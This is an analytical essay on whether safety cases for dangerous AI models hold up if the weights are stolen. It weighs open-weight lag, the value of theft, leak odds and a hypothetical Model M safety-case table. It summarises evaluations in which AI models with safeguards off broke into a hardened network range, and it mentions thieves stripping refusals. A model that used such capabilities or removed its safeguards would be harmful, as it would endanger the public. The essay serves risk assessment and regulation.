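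Developers of leading models are also losing the ability to make this argument. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the highest cyber level in its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards off. The test used a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took control of the research department's Windows systems in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168.

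The test was easier than a real attack would be. No security team was watching the network, AISI had switched off a Windows protection that conflicted with the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, OpenAI could hardly use these results to argue that a stolen copy would be harmless.

The developer of a smaller or older model may still be able to make the claim. But a thief can keep the weights for ten years, and Buhl and colleagues allow for only a year of improvements. AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could improve the results, and a thief could add all three later.

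### Little beyond what open-weight models allow

If anyone can download a model nearly as good as M, a thief gains little by stealing M. This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. To support it, M's developer has to know how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was around three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest general figure, measuring the lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1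 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, because the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.

The lag between open-weight and closed models is longer for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that on short tasks GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. Open models from 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 as of October.

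Comparisons of individual models vary. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest stages of a test that involved exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reports a smaller gap in tests by the evaluation company Vals. An open DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives in two simulated break-ins, against 81% for a restricted OpenAI model. In the harder break-in, which required moving from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek's model met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's met 27.

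A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in danger. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on AISI's hardened network, while GPT-6 Astra, released a few months later, succeeded in every run it completed. AISI also warns that its lag figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that it saw in closed models in April 2026.

The lag also depends on which model the thief takes. A thief who copies M a year after its launch probably gets nothing they couldn't download. One who copies a model before its release gets a longer lead than any of these figures because, as Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

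None of the figures covers biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. M's developer would have to measure the margin itself. It could give one group of novices M without safeguards and another group the best open-weight model with its refusals removed, then compare how far each group gets on harmless tasks that need the same skills. In the invented units used earlier, the threshold is 1 and unguarded M would add 5 to the risk. If the open model already adds 4.4, the stolen copy adds only 0.6 more, so the claim holds.

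But people would then face a total added risk of 5, five times the threshold. If every developer argues this way, each model can be slightly more dangerous than the last, and no developer is answerable for the total. A regulator who accepts the argument should therefore also track the total.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so once open models have caught up with M they stay caught up, which helps the claim. But they may take longer to catch up than the developer forecast. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that the lag of Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could widen to as much as nine months because of tighter controls on renting chips and better defences against distillation. Those defences may well be good for safety overall, but a developer that stops rivals from imitating its model also makes its weights worth more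 to a thief, and for longer.

### What a stolen copy is worth

Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he describes as hastily written, that several possible motives for theft are weak. A thief who sold access to the model online would compete with its developer, which has more chips and lower costs. The thief would also learn little about building better models, because the weights reveal little beyond the architecture. Other governments might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but Banerjee doubts this too, partly because open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind.

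He sees more value in stealing a model before its release, especially one that speeds up AI research. In his example, a country behind in the race steals a model that makes AI research five times as fast and uses it to overtake. He also accepts that a thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for bioterrorism or mass surveillance.

Banerjee allows one exception to the point that a thief would learn little. If the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents, a thief could get trade secrets out of it by asking. A reader who replied to the post doubted that today's leading models were trained on such material, but thought that the file itself might reveal useful details of the architecture, and perhaps some of the training data.

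A larger objection is that a copy's value to a thief is a poor guide to the harm it could do to others. A novice who wants to start a pandemic isn't hoping to make money from M. A low price could even increase the risk. At $100 million only governments could buy a copy, but at $10,000 the novice in M's safety case, who has up to $30,000, could afford one. Somebody who thinks the file is nearly worthless also has little reason to guard it. Banerjee's argument therefore gives a reason to expect fewer thefts of released models and some support for the claim about open-weight models, but it doesn't show that a theft would do little harm.

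### Only a few thieves, with no wish to do this harm

M's developer might argue that only the leading state-sponsored groups could get past its defences, and that no government wants novices to start a pandemic. To support this, it would need an outside assessment of which attackers its defences stop, and a judgement about the remaining attackers from people who study them. The claim about governments is plausible, but the developer also has to rule out resale, onward leaks and a change of mind.

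Banerjee's doubts about the price make resale seem less likely, but they don't apply to a spy who sells a private copy for personal gain. The file could also leak without the thief intending it. Mistral lost control of a model through a customer's employee, and a thief may guard the file less carefully than its developer did. If each holder has a 5% chance a year of losing control of the file, the chance of a leak within five years is about 23% with one holder and about 54% if the first holder shares it with two allies at the start.

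A government's intentions can also change because of a war, a coup or the collapse of the state, and its copy of M will still exist. The developer would be vouching for people it may never identify, for as long as M is dangerous.

Banerjee thinks governments are unlikely to publish a stolen model, because exposure of the theft would harm them diplomatically and the developer could easily recognise its own work. The developer could, for example, train the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. This is a fair argument that open publication is unlikely, but it doesn't cover a private sale, where the developer never gets to try the phrase.

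The number of capable thieves is probably growing too. Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours, and AISI's test shows how cheaply newer models can attack a hardened network. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. Still, an assessment of who could steal M is out of date once attackers have much better tools than the assessors used. If open-weight models catch up within six or seven months, criminals who can't get past the safeguards on closed models will have those tools too.

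### Dangerous only until defences catch up

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before everyone else has similar tools. A developer could similarly argue that a stolen model is dangerous only until defenders fix the weaknesses it can exploit. The evidence would be a list of those weaknesses and records of how quickly the people responsible have fixed similar ones before.

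A theft shortens the time defenders have to prepare. If they need six months from the day they get access, and a thief copies the weights after one month, the thief has five months to attack before the defenders are ready.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his claim that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Claude Mythos had leaked in April 2026. He had expected a leak to lead to more security incidents, but as an acceleration of risk rather than a step change. As evidence, he pointed to GLM-5.3, which he judged to have crossed the same capability threshold and which had been public for over a month with little visible effect. He also quotes an opposing view from Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, who said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster".

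A few weeks after Lambert made the claim, a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws led people to talk of a "Black October". Lambert still largely stands by his view, but he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software. The disclosures don't settle the argument, because people who disclose a flaw have usually looked for it in order to fix it. A rise in disclosures may therefore be as much a sign that defenders are working harder as that attackers are succeeding.

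Repairs can also help attackers until they reach users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users, so anyone who could read the code could learn where the flaws were. Lambert points out that an attacker who has found a flaw still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

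Some defenders also can't move quickly, whatever tools they have. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, says a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. The claim therefore has to hold for the slowest likely victim. M's developer can't use this claim, because nobody can name the date by which vaccines, treatments and checks on DNA orders will make a novice's pathogen harmless.

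### Knowledge missing from the weights

A developer that filtered dangerous material out of the training data can claim that a thief gets a model without the dangerous knowledge. The claim has to state a budget, for example that nobody who spends less than $100,000 on further training can get useful help from the model. To support it, the developer needs a record of what it removed and the results of attacks by outsiders who spent that much and could give the model any published paper.

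If theft cannot be ruled out, a safety case can still claim that the model lacks dangerous knowledge because that knowledge was filtered out of its training data. This claim fails once a richer thief has retrained the model and published the result. It can also fail if the model works out the missing steps from ordinary science, so a record of the filtering can't replace tests of the model. Developers can hardly make this claim about hacking, because attack and defence need the same skills, and filtering comes too late for M, which has already been trained.

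### A revised case for Model M

M's developer has the best chance of supporting the claim about open-weight models, but that claim will probably be false at launch. If the first trial with novices shows that the best open model adds 2 to the risk, compared with 5 for unguarded M, a public copy of M would add a further 3, which is three times the threshold. The developer forecasts that open models will reach 4.4 within six months, which would reduce the further risk from a public copy to 0.6, below the threshold. Until then, the developer has to rely on the weights staying secret and say openly what happens if they don't.

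The revised case covers both the official service and any copy of the weights. All its figures are invented.

| Part | Claim | Evidence | What suspends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Service | Novices using the official service add at most 0.2 to the risk | Red-team results and a record of prompt repairs | A way round the safeguards that lasts more than a month |
| B. Prevention | The chance of a theft is at most 5% a year, and only leading state groups or engineers with access could succeed | Outside assessment against RAND's levels, repeated with current AI tools | An intruder reaching any system that holds weights |
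| C. Detection | Alarms would catch at least 90% of thefts by less capable attackers; the case gives them no credit against state groups | Staged thefts on every route, and two years of complete logs | Too many missed exercises, or an outsider reporting an intrusion that no alarm flagged |
| D. Response | After an unexplained alarm, staff cut outbound connections and suspend B within an hour, and tell the government within a day | Unannounced drills | A drill that misses either deadline |
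| E. Fallback | From month six, a public copy would add at most 0.6 to what open-weight models already allow | Trials with novices, repeated every three months | A trial showing a larger margin |
| F. Residual risk | Before month six there is a 0.75% chance that a copy reaches novices, in which case it would add 3 | The 5% in B, and an estimate that 30% of thieves would let the copy spread in that time | Any suspected theft, or new evidence about who wants M |
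| G. Conclusion | The expected addition to the risk stays below 1, and after month six a public copy could not push it above 1 | A to F | The review at month six, or the suspension of any part above |

The 0.75% in part F is half of the yearly 5%, multiplied by a 30% chance that the thief lets the copy spread. Theft therefore adds an expected 0.0075 × 3, or about 0.02, which brings the total with the service to about 0.22. The 30% is mostly guesswork, but the conclusion does not depend on it much, because the total would be about 0.28 if every thief let the copy spread. For the total to reach 1, a copy would need a 27% chance of reaching novices within the six months.

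The safety case does not lower the 0.02 to account for the response. With the earlier figures for detection and response, the reduction would be only a tenth, far less than the uncertainty in the other numbers. The case includes detection and response mainly so that the developer stops making claims it knows are unsupported.

The developer also has to decide now what it will do if the trial at month six shows a margin of 1.5. Part E would then fail, and part F would continue past its planned end, with the chance of theft rising each month. The developer could ask the regulator to accept another three months of residual risk. It shouldn't be able to grant itself the extension, because by then it will have customers who depend on M.

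### What fails together when nobody notices

The revised case looks as though it has several layers, but an unnoticed theft defeats most of them at once.

| Part | If the developer notices the theft | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Staff find the route and close it | The route stays open, perhaps for M's successor as well |
| Detection | It has worked | The lack of an alarm counts as evidence that prevention works |
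| Response | It starts | It never starts |
| Residual risk | The developer replaces 0.75% with an estimate for a real thief | The figure stays at 0.75% |
| Fallback | Holds from month six if the trials are right | The same |

Before month six, if a theft goes unnoticed, the only part of the safety case that still holds is the part about the developer's own service, which does not apply to anyone who has the stolen copy. Only the fallback protects against the safety case becoming invalid without the developer knowing, because its truth does not depend on anyone detecting the theft.

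Two of the other candidates would not have protected against an unnoticed theft, because nobody could check whether the thieves would keep M to themselves and defenders would not know that they needed to hurry. Inability and missing knowledge would both still hold after an unnoticed theft, which is a good reason to prefer them for any model that can support them.

The links also tend to fail for the same reason. The earlier estimate of a 2.5% yearly chance of an unnoticed theft is based on the alarms missing half of all thefts, whoever commits them. But the attackers good enough to get in are also the most likely to avoid the alarms. If they escape notice 90% of the time, the chance is 4.5%. A single administrator account may also give access to both the weights and the access logs. Putting a separate team in charge of the logs helps with that, but not with an attacker who is more skilled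 than the defenders.

### Should a developer assume that its weights will be stolen?

Part G passes on average but fails badly if the theft happens. Whether a regulator should accept it depends on how to treat the possibility of theft, which is disputed.

On one view, a regulator should judge any dangerous model as if its weights will be stolen. A stolen copy is permanent, and the reported security of OpenAI and Anthropic would not stop the leading state groups. The people who estimate the chance of theft also work for the company that wants to sell the model, and if their estimate is too low, they will not learn of the mistake from a theft that nobody notices. On this view, nobody can check the 0.75% in part F, and the 3 is what matters. M would have to wait until month six. The rule is simple to apply, because it holds a closed model to the standard that a careful developer would meet before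 publishing the weights.

The opposing view is that this rule would forbid closed services that do more good than harm. Laboratories store dangerous viruses, and governments regulate the risk of theft without assuming that one will happen. Vaccine researchers would lose six months of access to M because of a theft that the developer considers less than 1% likely.

Some evidence suggests that restricted access to a dangerous model can help defenders. According to a post reproduced by Mediafax, a paper found that 13 large American companies given Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing disclosed about 120% more software flaws than a comparison group of 267 Chinese technology firms without access. Compared with 26 large companies outside China, the gain was about 40%. The lower figure is probably the safer one to use, because Anthropic chose the 13 companies and the paper counts only disclosed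 flaws. A 40% gain is still a real benefit, and a strict rule would have denied it to the companies.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued along similar lines in a July 2026 letter about open-weight models. According to CBS News, they accepted that the risks were real but opposed prohibition because defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed with a related argument, that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards. A government that agrees with the companies and allows open-weight models can't consistently forbid an equally capable closed model because somebody might steal it, since theft would only make that model's weights available too.

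A thief can copy M as soon as it exists, though both sides tend to argue about its release. Suppose M has a 4% yearly chance of being stolen while it is unreleased on the developer's servers, and offering it through more data centres raises that to 5%. Only the extra percentage point counts against offering it. Over six months that adds about 0.005 to the expected risk, which the benefits of vaccine research might easily outweigh. The assumption of theft is a much stronger reason not to train such a model, or not to finish training it, until security is good enough.

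The difference between the two views also depends on the size of the harm. If a public copy of some later model would add 500 instead of 3, a 0.75% chance of it reaching novices would add 3.75 to the expected risk, and the model would fail under either rule. The regulator doesn't need to settle the dispute for harms that large, but it matters for models like M, where the harm is several times the threshold and the chance is small.

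For those models, a reasonable compromise is to assume theft only by the attackers that the developer can't show it would stop. In M's case these are the leading state groups and its own engineers with access. The regulator would then ask what these attackers would do with a copy, and whether they could keep it from everyone else. The case would no longer depend on the 5%, but on the 30% chance that a stolen copy spreads before month six. At 30%, the expected addition is 0.9, or 1.1 with the service included, so M would narrowly fail, though it would narrowly pass at 25%. The developer knows no more than anyone else about how foreign intelligence services guard their files, so a government with its own intelligence on them should set that figure.
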